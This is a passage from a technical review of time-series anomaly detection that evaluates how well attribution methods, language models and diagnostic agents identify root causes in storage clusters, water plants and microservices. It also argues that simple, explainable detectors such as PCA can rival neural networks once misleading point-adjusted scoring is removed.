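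They tested 18 detectors, ten of which learned from the normal runs. The leading group was OmniAnomaly, USAD, a plain autoencoder, a CNN forecaster and KMeansAD, which clusters windows and scores each window by its distance from its cluster's centre. The differences among them were not statistically significant.

To test explanations, the team ranked the metrics by how much each contributed to the anomaly score, for each of OmniAnomaly, the CNN and KMeansAD. They graded the rankings with NDCG, which gives more credit for correct metrics near the top. A correct metric in place i earns 1 / log₂(i + 1) points, so first place is worth 1, second 0.63 and third 0.5. NDCG divides the total by the highest possible total. If three metrics are affected and only the top three places count, a ranking with correct metrics in first and third place scores 1.5 / 2.13, or about 0.70.

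| Failure | Affected metrics (average) | CNN | KMeansAD | OmniAnomaly | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One disk | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Several disks at once | 12 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Several disks, at different times | 11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| One server | 47 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Several servers, at different times | 94 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
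| Slowly degrading server | 47 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Storage nodes on one server | 47 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Storage nodes on several servers at once | 101 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Storage nodes, at different times | 115 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

No detector beat the random order by more than 0.03 on any kind of failure. Averaged over the nine kinds, the random order scored 0.24, the CNN 0.23, OmniAnomaly 0.21 and KMeansAD 0.20.

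Rankings score higher by chance when more metrics count as correct, so the higher numbers near the bottom of the table don't show that the detectors explained those failures better. When 101 of 171 metrics count, even a random ranking will usually have many of them near the top. With one failed disk, only four metrics count, and a random ranking scores about 4/171.

Some of this failure may come from the labels, which mark as correct only the metrics of the components that the team directly targeted. When a server drops off the network, about a third of all client requests fail, so the throughput of the whole cluster falls. A detector that ranks total throughput first has picked up a real effect of the fault but gets no credit for it.

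The labels may also be too broad. Each server has 47 metrics, 19 of its own and 28 for its storage devices. When storage nodes fail on one server, the average number of affected metrics is also 47. The labels therefore seem to mark every metric of a server as anomalous when a single process is killed, including those of disks that kept working. If so, a perfectly faithful explanation could still score poorly.

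All three detectors scored 0.00 when the team disconnected a single disk. The labels are a weaker explanation for this result, because the disk's four metrics should have changed and the rest of the cluster is designed to keep running without it.

Stanzione and colleagues tested only the simplest kind of attribution, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Nobody has yet reported how well SHAP, LEMNA or ARCANA would do on SHAD. Still, the result shows that a team can't assume an accurate detector will also rank the metrics well.

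### Eight attacks out of ten

Earlier results were much more encouraging. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) lists the sensors that a CNN flagged in ten attacks on SWaT. In eight of the attacks, the CNN flagged a sensor or actuator that the attacker had manipulated.

Those ten attacks, out of the 32 that Fung and colleagues used, are the ones on the plant's first stage. Each list contained up to four names and counted as correct if any of them was right. Only five names appear in the lists: a flow meter, a level sensor, a valve and two pumps. If the network could name only those five, random lists of the same lengths would have included a manipulated part in between five and six of the ten attacks. So eight is better than chance, but much less impressive than it would be if the network could have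 named any of the 51 sensors.

The same paper includes a harder test on a simulated water network, where the attackers hid their work by replaying old, normal readings. An autoencoder's list of most strongly flagged sensors included the manipulated part in four of the seven attacks, while the CNN's list included it in none.

Kravchik and Shabtai acknowledge that their method reports everything an attack affects, without separating the cause from its consequences, and they doubt that anyone could generally do better with this kind of data. A plant's controllers read their inputs and respond within milliseconds, while SWaT stores one reading a second, so the false reading and the first reactions to it can appear in the same row. This problem should be worse in SHAD, which has one reading a minute, and it would also limit what an operator could gain from knowing when an anomaly started.

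In a more recent test on SWaT, the number of correct explanations depended on what counted as correct. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns which sensors influence each other and draws the strongest links on a map of the plant. The detector raised an alarm for 20 of 41 attacks and located 15 of them correctly. For 12 of the 20, the links at least partly matched known causes and effects in the plant.

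The detector named a correct part in 75% of the alarms, or 37% of the attacks. To count as correct, it had to name at least one part that was either the true source or directly affected by it. In one attack on a pressure sensor, it named a flow meter, the pressure sensor and a pump, in that order. This counts as a success, but it would have been a failure if only the first name counted. Under SHAD's rules, only the pressure sensor would have earned credit. Koistinen and colleagues say the detector often misses the true source when the effects of an attack spread, because the errors of other devices dominate. They also judged for themselves which parts were linked to each attack, using published descriptions of the plant, and note that they are not experts in running it.

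Their examples include an attack on AIT504. Papers number SWaT's attacks differently, but this is probably the one that Fung's team calls attack 10. The alarm came about five minutes after the attack began, later than the GRU's alarm. The detector still named AIT504, so a late alarm evidently doesn't always prevent a detector from naming the right sensor.

Checking the location of alarms can also expose detectors that are right by luck. When Koistinen and colleagues gave their detector only summaries of SWaT's network traffic, it raised alarms during nine attacks, which would count as nine successes judged by timing alone. But the alarms consistently pointed to the wrong controllers, and the team concluded that the detector had caught the attacks by chance.

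### Explanations that nobody can mark as wrong

Many benchmarks can't show whether an explanation names the right sensor, because their labels mark only when the anomaly occurred. Jacob, Song and colleagues (2020) went further than most in *Exathlon*. They ran ten data-processing applications on a four-computer cluster over two and a half months and recorded 2,283 metrics every second. They disturbed some runs with events such as bursts of input, competition for processor time and crashed processes, producing 97 anomalies of six types.

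For each anomaly, the labels give the type, the period of the root cause, and the period of the effects that continue after it. A crash of one kind of process led to anomalies that lasted from 2 minutes to 2.8 hours, so the effects can continue long after the cause. A researcher could use the start of the root-cause period to repeat the experiment in which LEMNA improved so much.

However, the labels don't identify which of the 2,283 metrics each event affected. Jacob and colleagues instead score explanations on conciseness, consistency and accuracy. An operator would want all three, but an explanation can be short and consistent while naming the same wrong metric every time. The autoencoder in the three-sensor example does this whenever sensor 1 fails.

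### Helpful charts and correct ones

The ring chart, which the Boxberg operators rated highest of the explanations, ranks sensors by raw error. For the three neural detectors that Fung and colleagues tested, the sensor ranked first this way was the wrong one in 61% to 76% of detected cases.

The Boxberg chart may have an extra disadvantage because it covers the whole anomaly, and the raw-error ranking in the water and chemical plants became less accurate over time.

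The operators could still be right to find the chart useful. Kravchik and Shabtai argue that showing the area of an attack is valuable even when the exact point is wrong. If the chart ranks a flow meter first and the fault is in the pump beside it, a technician sent to the meter will probably find the pump. But in the attack on SWaT's pressure sensor, the top-ranked flow meter belongs to a distant stage of the plant, and a technician sent there would have found nothing wrong with it. None of these studies measured how far the top-ranked sensor was from the real fault, which might be the fairest test of a chart used to decide where to look.

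Operators can't judge from a demonstration how often a chart points to the right sensor, because a chart that points to the wrong one looks just as clear. A plant could measure this from its own maintenance records. Each time a technician confirms a fault, someone would note where the chart had ranked the sensors on the faulty part. After a few dozen faults, the plant would have its own version of the table of first, fifth and tenth places.

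## Can language models supply the missing reasons?

Even when an attribution ranks the right sensor first, the operator has to work out what happened. A language model might help, because it can read manuals and maintenance records as well as measurements, and write its answer in sentences. Ideally it would name the clogged strainer instead of listing flow and pressure.

### Connecting a language model to a detector

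The simplest way to use a language model is to put the readings into the prompt as text. Cherkaoui (2025), in *Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection and Explanation*, tried this with four small open models, one sensor at a time. When asked for anomalies, IBM's Granite 3.2 returned a fragment of code and a remark about the end of the school year. DeepSeek-R1 gave contradictory positions for the start and end of an anomaly.

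Mistral v0.2 followed the instructions, so Cherkaoui used it for the main tests. On data from the SMAP satellite, its F1 was 0.24, or 0.26 when the prompt included a stretch of normal readings. The best trained detector in the comparison scored 0.82. All four models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so larger ones would probably do better. But long records are awkward to write out as text, since one 18-hour run of the storage cluster in SHAD comes to about 175,000 numbers.

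A plot is much more compact. According to *AnomSeer* (2026), language models that accept images detect anomalies more reliably from line plots than from raw numbers, but they tend to reason by coarse "eyeballing". The prompt in *Tiny but Trusted* (2026) tells the model to reason only from what is visible and to estimate values from the axis labels. An operator could check that reasoning against the same plot, although a slow drift of half a degree may not be visible to the operator or the model.

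Researchers can also train a separate network to convert the series into features that the language model processes alongside words. *A Survey of Reasoning and Agentic Systems in Time Series* (2025) describes one such system, ChatTS, which learned from synthetic questions and answers about trends, seasonal patterns and anomalies.

Finally, the language model can run after the detector, using the alert, an attribution and documents about the plant. *LEAD* (Chandrayan, Zidi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-stage system along these lines for industrial machines. Statistical methods first pick out suspicious stretches in data such as temperature and vibration. A language model then adds knowledge of the machines and writes a summary. Screening first saves money because language models are slower and more expensive to run.

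This arrangement can give the model facts the detector never had, such as the date of the last overhaul. But if the attribution points to a healthy sensor, the model may write a convincing paragraph about that sensor.

### AXIS and learned features

Lan, Le and colleagues (2025), in *AXIS*, built a system that gives a language model both numbers and learned features. The user picks a stretch of one sensor's readings and asks a question about it. Suppose the stretch covers 30 readings out of 500. The software prepares three inputs, which Lan and colleagues call hints:

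1. It rescales the 30 readings by the mean and standard deviation of the whole series, multiplies them by 100, rounds them and writes them out as text. A reading 1.23 standard deviations above the mean becomes 123.
2. A separate network processes all 500 readings and produces features for each moment. The software keeps those for the 30 chosen moments and converts them into the format that the language model uses for words. They can show, for example, that the same oscillation occurs throughout the series.
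3. It adds a small set of learned features that are the same for every series and every question.

Lan and colleagues train the feature network first, then the part that converts its output. They don't change the language model's parameters.

To get training data, they generated artificial series, added spikes, level shifts and other patterns, and kept the unaltered versions for comparison. One language model wrote a question about each series. Another, given both versions, wrote the reference answer. For the tests, Gemini 2.5 graded each system's answers out of 5.

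| System | Multiple choice | Open-ended | True or false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AXIS | 4.19 | 3.02 | 3.65 |
| GPT-4o with a plot | 4.09 | 2.68 | 2.64 |
| AnomLLM, numbers from the stretch only | 3.78 | 2.84 | 3.32 |
| AnomLLM, numbers from the whole series | 3.13 | 2.86 | 2.88 |
| ChatTS | 3.29 | 2.19 | 2.79 |

Human raters also ranked AXIS first, on average, for all three kinds of question. But AXIS had trained on examples from this benchmark, and the other systems apparently had not.

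Lan and colleagues removed the hints one at a time. Without the features from the whole series, the true-or-false score fell from 3.65 to 2.44, which is good evidence that these features carry useful information. Without the third hint, which contains nothing about the series in question, the open-ended score fell from 3.02 to 2.33, slightly further than it did without the numbers (2.41). A good part of the open-ended score therefore seems to come from having learned what kind of answer scores well on the benchmark.

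The grading may also be lenient. In one published example, AXIS correctly chose the answer that a stretch was stable. It received the full 5 points even though it mentioned "a brief increase at steps 6 and 7 (2.27, 1.73, 2.38)", which lists three values for two steps.

AXIS works on one sensor at a time, and the user has to specify where to look. For the pump, it might explain that flow dropped at 10:00 and stayed low, unlike the rest of the day. That would be easier to read than a score, but the operator could see the same thing on a trend display.

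### Time-RA and training on written reasoning

*Time-RA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the language model itself on worked examples. It introduces RATs40K, a collection of about 40,000 stretches of real data from ten fields. Each stretch comes with a plot and a short text about where the data came from and what the variables mean. The model has to output a verdict on whether the stretch is anomalous, the type of anomaly, and the reasoning. There are 14 types for single series and six for several series together, such as one variable's trend diverging from the others.

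Writing 40,000 explanations by hand would have taken a long time, so Yang and colleagues had language models do it. A group that included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote candidate answers, and GPT-4 chose among them and corrected them. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to maximise the average of

log P_θ(y | x)

where x is the readings, text and plot, and y is the three-part reference answer. In other words, the model learns to make the reference answer more probable.

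Yang and colleagues found that this training and including plots each helped the models classify anomalies better and reason more consistently. The trained models also outperformed traditional detectors on real datasets that were not in the training data. Performance varied in complex cases.

It is less clear whether the reasoning is right. Yang and colleagues measured how closely each explanation resembled the reference text, and had GPT-4 rate its logic from 1 to 5. But a wrong explanation can closely resemble a correct one. "The strainer is clogged" and "The strainer is not clogged" differ by four characters out of 27, which makes them 85% similar by a common formula. The references also came from language models, not from anyone who had inspected the equipment, so a model that learned to repeat GPT-4's mistakes would score well.

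The types also describe the shape of the data. "One trend diverges from the others" is a symptom, and an operator would still have to find the fault that caused it.

### Five models and a storage cluster

Stanzione and colleagues could check answers against real faults, because they had injected the failures in SHAD themselves. They tested models from the Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama and Mistral families. Each model got a single call per series, in one of three formats:

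- a set of standard statistics for each of the 171 metrics
- an image with a small plot for each metric
- a description of that image, which the same model had written.

The model then had to output whether there was an anomaly, at least one affected metric, and the anomaly's time, type and severity. The table shows each model's average over the three formats. The first three columns are F1 scores, and the last two give the share of correct answers.

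| Model family | Anomaly present | Type of failure | Severity | Affected metric | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.6% | 11.9% |
| Gemini | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Mistral | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Llama | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Grok | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The models identified the type of failure best from images, but their average F1 was still only 0.21. Most models reported an anomaly in almost every series, whether or not it contained one, and tended to attribute anomalies to disks. Grok instead judged most series normal.

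The models named an affected metric only 1% to 2% of the time on average, depending on the format, which looks worse than guessing. When one server fails, the labels list 47 of the 171 metrics as affected, so a randomly chosen metric would be right 27% of the time. Guessing would do about as badly as the models only when a single disk fails, which affects four metrics. Either the models systematically picked unaffected metrics, or their answers were graded more strictly than the wording of the question implies.

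Stanzione and colleagues then gave the models some of the answers, to imitate a perfect detector and perfect attribution. Telling the models there was an anomaly raised their accuracy in identifying the affected metric by 7.2 percentage points and the time by 7.9, but raised the F1 for identifying the type of failure by only 0.02.

Also telling the models which components were affected brought the gain to 14.5 points for the time and 0.05 for the type. The severity score hardly changed. If these gains are measured from the models' original scores, the average was still only about 20% for the time and 0.23 for the type. The low score for the type is surprising, because knowing that the affected components are disks should be almost enough to identify a disk failure. Better attribution alone would not have been enough for these models to identify the time and type reliably.

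The test was deliberately basic. The models couldn't zoom in on a metric, run a calculation or look anything up, and they had no training on this system. Fitting plots of 171 metrics into one image also left little room for each. Stanzione and colleagues suggest examining metrics separately or reasoning in several stages. A larger model doesn't necessarily do better. With images, Mistral Medium got the time right in 14% of cases and Mistral Large in 7%.

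### Agents that can investigate

An agent is a language model that can use tools, so it can request data, read the result and decide what to check next. Most tests of whether agents can find root causes use microservices, the small programs that call one another to run a large website. Besides metrics, these programs produce logs, which are lines of text about what they were doing, and traces, which record the calls between them.

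*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang et al., 2026) compared 15 methods on 90 failures from eight public datasets. Each method received the incident period, an earlier healthy period, a list of components and the recorded data, and had to rank the likely causes. The table gives the share of failures for which the top-ranked cause was correct. For methods that use language models, this figure is an average over up to three mid-priced models: GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5.

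| Method | Top answer correct |
| --- | --- |
| Codex, a general coding agent | 77% |
| Agent that writes database queries | 73% |
| One call with prepared evidence | 65% |
| FoA, the best specialised agent | 53% |
| NSigma, the best method without a language model | 39% |
| Random order | 5.5% |

NSigma ranks components by how far their metrics have risen above normal, much like a raw-error ranking. The specialised agents follow procedures their designers wrote in advance, such as fixed stages or votes among several models. They did worse than agents that could choose their own steps.

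The best result was 88.9%, from GPT-6.1 Sol running in Codex with extra reasoning. This setup took 277 seconds and cost about 26 cents per case. With the database agent, the same model reached 85.6% in 45 seconds. The study excluded Anthropic's Fable and Opus models because of cost, so the best result possible with current models may be higher.

One case shows how the agents outperformed the rankings. In a web shop, a configuration fault cut off the inventory service, which tracks stock. The shopping cart kept calling it and getting errors, but the inventory service logged none because no requests reached it. Its request count fell from about 1,450 a minute to zero. NSigma checks for increases, so it ranked that metric second to last out of 373.

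The database agent, running on GPT-6 Luna, first found that the cart was failing. It then searched the logs and found 1,291 lines showing that the inventory service had refused the cart's connections. After confirming that requests to the inventory service had stopped, it named that service as the cause. FoA followed a procedure that didn't include reading logs, and named the cart as the cause.

A single call also worked in this case and, with GPT-6 Astra, was right in 82% of all cases. So a single call can't be the only reason for the poor results on SHAD. Bi and colleagues gave their models a filtered package of the metrics that had moved, log lines from before and during the fault, and a map of which service calls which. The models were probably newer too, so it's hard to tell how much each difference mattered.

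The agents had advantages an operator wouldn't have. They were always given the correct incident period, and Bi and colleagues excluded cases where they found no trace of the fault in the data. Answers from the cheaper models also varied between runs. Codex with GPT-6 Luna got 62%, 69% and 76% on three runs through the same 90 cases, while Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol stayed between 86.7% and 87.8%.

Scores are lower on ITBench-AA, which tests agents on failures in similar cloud systems. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes it as 59 incidents written by people and based on real events. When Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) announced the benchmark in May, the leading models all scored below 50%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* listed GPT-5.6 Sol first at 56.2%, then Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%. The measure, "average precision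 at full recall", appears to give credit only if the agent names every contributing component, and to deduct for any it names that did not contribute, so it is stricter than checking the top answer.

Progress has probably been fast. Jha et al. reported that agents resolved only 11.4% of the comparable scenarios in *ITBench*, the 2025 benchmark on which ITBench-AA is based, although the scoring was different.

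All these results come from software, where logs record problems unusually well. A log line containing "connection refused" and the name of the inventory service is close to a diagnosis, whereas a clogged strainer produces no log. An agent in a power station could still search the alarm list, the maintenance records and the operators' notes, but these benchmarks don't show how often that would be enough for a diagnosis. In Bi and colleagues' ten metrics-only cases, the database agent was right 96% of the time and NSigma 80%, so a simple ranking was already fairly good.

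### Does the text have to explain the detector?

A language model's explanation can be fluent and plausible but unrelated to why the detector raised its alert. In the three-sensor example, sensor 1 is faulty and reads 1, while sensors 2 and 3 correctly read 0. Because of smearing, sensor 2 contributes the most to the autoencoder's score. A language model given a plot of the readings might write that sensor 1 jumped while the others stayed level, so its probe has probably failed. That would be right about the plant but would not be a faithful account of the score. If the model were given the raw-error ranking instead, it might write that sensor 2 is reading 0.40 too low, which would be faithful to the score but would send the technician to a healthy sensor.

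If operators want to know what broke, then the detector's job is to get their attention, and the explanation should be judged against the actual fault. This seems right for an operator who can dispatch a technician. It also makes the explanation testable, since a repair eventually shows whether it was correct. Bi and colleagues grade their agents this way, whereas the grades for AXIS and Time-RA depend largely on other language models' ratings of the writing.

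But a language model may name the right cause by luck. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tested 11 language models on 754 cloud failures and recorded the evidence each model collected. The best accuracy was 0.78 on one system and 0.68 on the other. In 33.1% and 29.4% of cases, GPT-5 named the right cause without having gathered the evidence needed to confirm it. *DataTrace* (2026) mentions a similar finding from another benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0. An operator who doesn't yet know the cause can't tell these lucky answers from well-supported ones, and the reasons the model gives may make both look equally solid.

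Requiring the model to cite its evidence helps with this. In the web shop case, the single-call method gave the number of a log item showing that refused connections had risen from 43 before the fault to 609 during it. The operator can look up that item in seconds. The citation doesn't prove that the item led the model to its answer, but it lets the operator judge the answer without trusting the model.

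False alarms are harder to handle. The root-cause benchmarks contain only real failures, so they don't measure what an agent writes when nothing has broken. On SHAD, most of the models reported anomalies in normal runs as well. If an alert comes from a harmless change, such as a larger impeller, there is no fault to judge the text against. An engineer then needs the faithful explanation, that the detector has never seen readings like these, to decide whether to retrain it.

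## Does an explainable detector have to be less accurate?

A plant can avoid unfaithful explanations by choosing a detector that is explainable by design. Such a detector needs no separate explanation because its own decision rule can serve as the reason for the alert. Several kinds exist, some much older than neural detectors. People usually worry that they catch fewer faults.

### Broken rules, close matches and prototypes

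The oldest kind of explainable detector checks rules that engineers have written. A rule can be a limit on one sensor or a physical invariant, which is a relation between sensors that holds as long as the plant is intact. For example, if a tank has a cross-section of 2 square metres, and 10 cubic metres of water flow in every hour while 6 flow out, the level should rise by 2 metres an hour. If it rises by only 0.5 metres, 3 cubic metres an hour are unaccounted for, and the alert can give that figure as its reason. An operator can check the arithmetic on paper. The operator still has to find the fault, but there are only a few places to look: the tank may be leaking, or the inflow, outflow or level sensor may be wrong.

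Another kind of detector keeps a record of normal operation and finds the stretch most similar to the new readings. The distance between the two is the anomaly score. Researchers call a stretch that is unusually far from its nearest match a discord.

*PUPAE* (Der, Yeh and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with electrical recordings of insects feeding on plants. The distance from each normal stretch to its nearest match averaged 2.105, with a standard deviation of 0.114. The paper sets the threshold three standard deviations above the average, at about 2.45. One suspicious stretch was 24.57 from its nearest match. To explain that alert, a display only has to overlay the curves of the stretch and its match.

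Neural networks can be explainable by design too. Sánchez-Ferrera, Wetzer and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoX-AD*, build one around learned typical examples, or prototypes. They take normal series and make altered copies that imitate the anomalies they expect. For water-flow records from Yorkshire, they multiply the normal flow by factors between 1.4 and 2.9 to imitate leaks of three sizes. The network learns three prototypes for each alteration and three for unaltered series, and classifies a series by how close its code is to each prototype. The anomaly score of a new series is

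−log p

where p is the probability that the network assigns to "unaltered". If p is 0.9, the score is about 0.1, and if p is 0.05, it is about 3.0. The display shows the nearest prototype as a curve. If that prototype stands for a large leak, the operator gets a likely type of fault as well as something to compare the readings with. It isn't quite the whole reason for the score, because the network weighs the distances to all 12 prototypes.

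To measure how much the prototypes reduce accuracy, Sánchez-Ferrera and colleagues trained a version of the network without them. The table shows the AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Data | ProtoX-AD | Without prototypes | Best of three simple methods | ProtoX-AD with learned alterations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial curves | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.918 | 0.830 |
| Yearly temperatures, first source | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.912 | 0.839 |
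| Yearly temperatures, second source | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.867 | 0.566 |
| Yorkshire water flow | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.976 | 0.470 |

Using prototypes lowered the score by 0.06 on one dataset and by almost nothing on the others. But the method depends heavily on knowing what kinds of anomalies to look for, as the last column shows. When the network had to learn its own alterations, it did worse than the best simple method on every dataset, and most of its prototypes no longer looked like anomalies.

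The real-world tests were also easier than they look. A year in the temperature data counts as anomalous if its annual figure is more than 0.25 degrees from the baseline. Averaging the 12 months and applying that limit should therefore be almost perfectly accurate, and it is easier to explain than any prototype. The Yorkshire labels come from a similar limit on the night-time flow. These results show that a network can become explainable with little loss of accuracy, but they provide little evidence about faults that a simple limit would miss.

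### "Like this, except for that"

*PUPAE* begins with maintenance staff at an oil refinery who get an alert and must decide whether to send a hydraulic engineer, or an intern to replace the battery in a sensor. Der and colleagues read manuals, checklists and technical papers and interviewed experts in several fields. They found that practitioners usually describe an anomaly as a familiar pattern with something wrong, as in "like ATMs 1 and 2, except for a large spike".

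Their software produces descriptions in the same form:

1. Find the normal stretch nearest to the anomaly.
2. Try a small set of edits on the anomaly, such as stretching it in time, smoothing it, removing a trend or ignoring a short section.
3. For each edit, divide the distance to the normal stretch after the edit by the distance before it.
4. Report the edit with the lowest ratio.

Some edits carry a penalty, because ignoring enough of a curve would make it match almost anything.

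The insect recording with a distance of 24.57 closely matched a normal pattern once the software stretched it by 9%, so the explanation is that the insect did something normal, but faster. In a heart recording, letting the beats shift slightly in time cut the distance from 15.3 to 2.3. The anomaly was a short beat followed by a long one, which a cardiologist recognised as a known irregularity. Shifting didn't reduce a later anomaly in the same recording, but smoothing almost removed it, so it was probably noise. A doctor would treat these two anomalies very differently, even though a detector might give both high scores.

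Someone who knows the system still has to decide what the description means. Der and colleagues note that noise in a hospital recording usually comes from nearby power lines and can be ignored. In oil and gas equipment, short bursts of noise can come from cavitation (bubbles that form when the pressure drops sharply), which may precede a serious failure.

To test the method, they added one of eight kinds of corruption to each of 9,600 normal series. A discord detector found 7,831 of the anomalies, and PUPAE named the right corruption for 84% of those, or 69% of the full set. It was always right about noise and changes of speed, but was right about only 57% of sudden shifts in level and 44% of anomalies with distorted timing. The test suited the method, because each kind of corruption corresponded to one of its edits. A real fault might match none of these edits, or need two at once, which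 PUPAE doesn't allow.

PUPAE can run after any detector, so on its own it adds an explanation after the detection. Paired with a discord detector, it comes close to being explainable by design, because both use the distance to the nearest normal stretch. However, all its examples involve one series at a time. If a pump's flow and pressure stopped moving in opposite directions, each curve might still match a normal one, so comparing them separately could miss the change.

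### What the trade-off claims

The supposed trade-off is that, among the available detectors, the most accurate are not the most explainable. This doesn't imply that a complicated detector must be accurate, or that making a particular detector explainable must make it less accurate. The ProtoX-AD experiment tests that last claim by comparing two versions of one network. Testing the trade-off itself requires comparing different designs and measuring how explainable each one is. Researchers have no agreed measure of explainability, so they usually compare simple detectors with complicated ones.

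Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that explainable models often do not have to be less accurate. She wrote that simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities and the data is carefully prepared. If many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. People can also find mistakes more easily in a model they understand, so explainability can improve accuracy.

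One of Rudin's examples is a short list of rules that predicts re-arrest from a person's age, sex and number of previous offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts that may take more than 130 factors into account. Rudin acknowledged that a good simple model can take more skill and computing time to build.

Her argument was mainly about classifiers, which learn from labelled examples. Those labels let anyone check whether a simple model is as accurate as a complicated one. A plant with few labelled faults can't easily make that comparison, so it also can't easily show that the complicated detector is more accurate.

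The main reply is that large systems have dependencies that simple rules miss. The 171 metrics in SHAD form 14,535 pairs, too many to write a rule for each. This is a good argument against relying on handwritten rules, but not against every simple model. Principal component analysis (PCA), the linear method from the three-sensor example, learns how all the metrics vary together without anyone listing the pairs.

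A linear model has trouble when the relation between its variables changes. Suppose a building uses the same valve for heating and cooling. Opening the valve by one unit raises the room temperature by half a degree in winter and lowers it by half a degree in summer. A linear model trained on equal amounts of data from both seasons would learn that the valve has no effect. A neural network that also takes the season as an input could learn both relations. An engineer could also capture both by fitting one linear model for each season, but would have to know that the seasons matter.

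### One hit that counts as a hundred

For years, point adjustment kept published scores from showing whether explainable detectors have to be less accurate. It counts a whole anomaly as found if the detector flags any part of it. If 1,000 points contain one anomaly of 100 points, and a detector flags ten points with only one inside the anomaly, point adjustment still credits it with finding all 100 anomalous points.

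| | Plain count | With point adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anomalous points counted as found | 1 | 100 |
| False alarms | 9 | 9 |
| Precision | 1/10 = 0.10 | 100/109 = 0.92 |
| Recall | 1/100 = 0.01 | 100/100 = 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

A tenth of the flagged points were anomalous, the same share as in the whole dataset, so the detector did no better than picking points at random. After point adjustment, its score was nearly perfect.

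The adjustment counts one lucky hit as 100 detected points, but a false alarm as only one error. A detector that flagged 3% of the points at random would hit the anomaly about 95% of the time. When it did, its adjusted F1 would be 0.88 with the expected 27 false alarms. Longer anomalies take fewer random flags to hit. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues showed that random predictions could outscore the best published detectors under this adjustment.

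Adjusted F1 is particularly unfair to a steady, simple detector. A noisy score that occasionally jumps above the threshold will eventually do so during every long anomaly, while a smooth score may stay below it throughout a faint anomaly and earn no credit. Researchers who choose between designs by adjusted F1 may therefore favour noisy detectors.

### Simple detectors under plain scoring

In *Position*, Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored published detectors and some very simple ones with and without the adjustment. The table gives the adjusted F1 first and the plain F1 second for SWaT (a water treatment plant), WADI (a water distribution network) and SMD (server data).

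| Detector | SWaT | WADI | SMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 0.963 / 0.218 | 0.783 / 0.101 | 0.894 / 0.080 |
| Range check | 0.234 / 0.231 | 0.129 / 0.101 | 0.297 / 0.132 |
| Discords (MERLIN) | 0.934 / 0.217 | 0.560 / 0.335 | 0.886 / 0.384 |
| Nearest normal moment | 0.847 / 0.782 | 0.372 / 0.281 | 0.833 / 0.463 |
| PCA error | 0.895 / 0.833 | 0.621 / 0.501 | 0.921 / 0.572 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.831 / 0.773 | 0.387 / 0.281 | 0.804 / 0.415 |
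| GDN | 0.866 / 0.810 | 0.767 / 0.347 | 0.929 / 0.526 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 / 0.765 | 0.560 / 0.209 | 0.923 / 0.426 |

Random guessing beats every real detector on SWaT and WADI when the adjustment is applied. Without it, PCA scores highest on all three datasets, ahead of the neural networks.

The range check raises an alert when any sensor leaves the range it covered in training. It is the easiest detector in the table to explain and, by plain F1, one of the worst. On WADI it did no better than guessing. Its F1 rose from 0.101 to 0.465 when Sarfraz and colleagues used a version of WADI with 15 fewer sensors, possibly because some of those sensors regularly leave their training range during normal operation. So the reply to Rudin holds for the simplest rules. PCA, a linear model, beat the range check, which suggests that many of these anomalies show up in the relations between sensors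 and that a linear model is enough to catch them.

Discords did much better on single series. On four blood pressure recordings, MERLIN's plain F1 ranged from 0.80 to 0.99, and PCA's from 0.75 to 1.00. A plant that monitors a few important sensors could use discords, but the SWaT result is a reason not to use them for 51 sensors at once.

Sarfraz and colleagues then checked what the neural networks had learned by training a one-layer linear model to imitate each network's predictions and using it as the detector instead. On SWaT, GDN scored 0.810 and its linear imitation 0.808. TranAD, another neural detector, scored 0.799 and its imitation 0.800. The networks may well have learned something more complicated, but it hardly helped them find these anomalies.

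PCA's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. For each detector, Sarfraz and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the test data and reported the result from the best of several ways of rescaling the errors. On SWaT, PCA's F1 ranged from 0.756 to 0.833 depending on the rescaling, a wider gap than its lead over GDN. GDN and TranAD also scored slightly higher than PCA on SWaT by area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds (0.762 and 0.764 against 0.744). A safer conclusion is that the networks showed no clear advantage on SWaT.

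Sarfraz and colleagues warn that the SWaT dataset is flawed and say researchers should stop using it as a benchmark. Much of the evidence on attribution also comes from SWaT, so readers may need to treat it with the same caution.

### The raw signal as a detector

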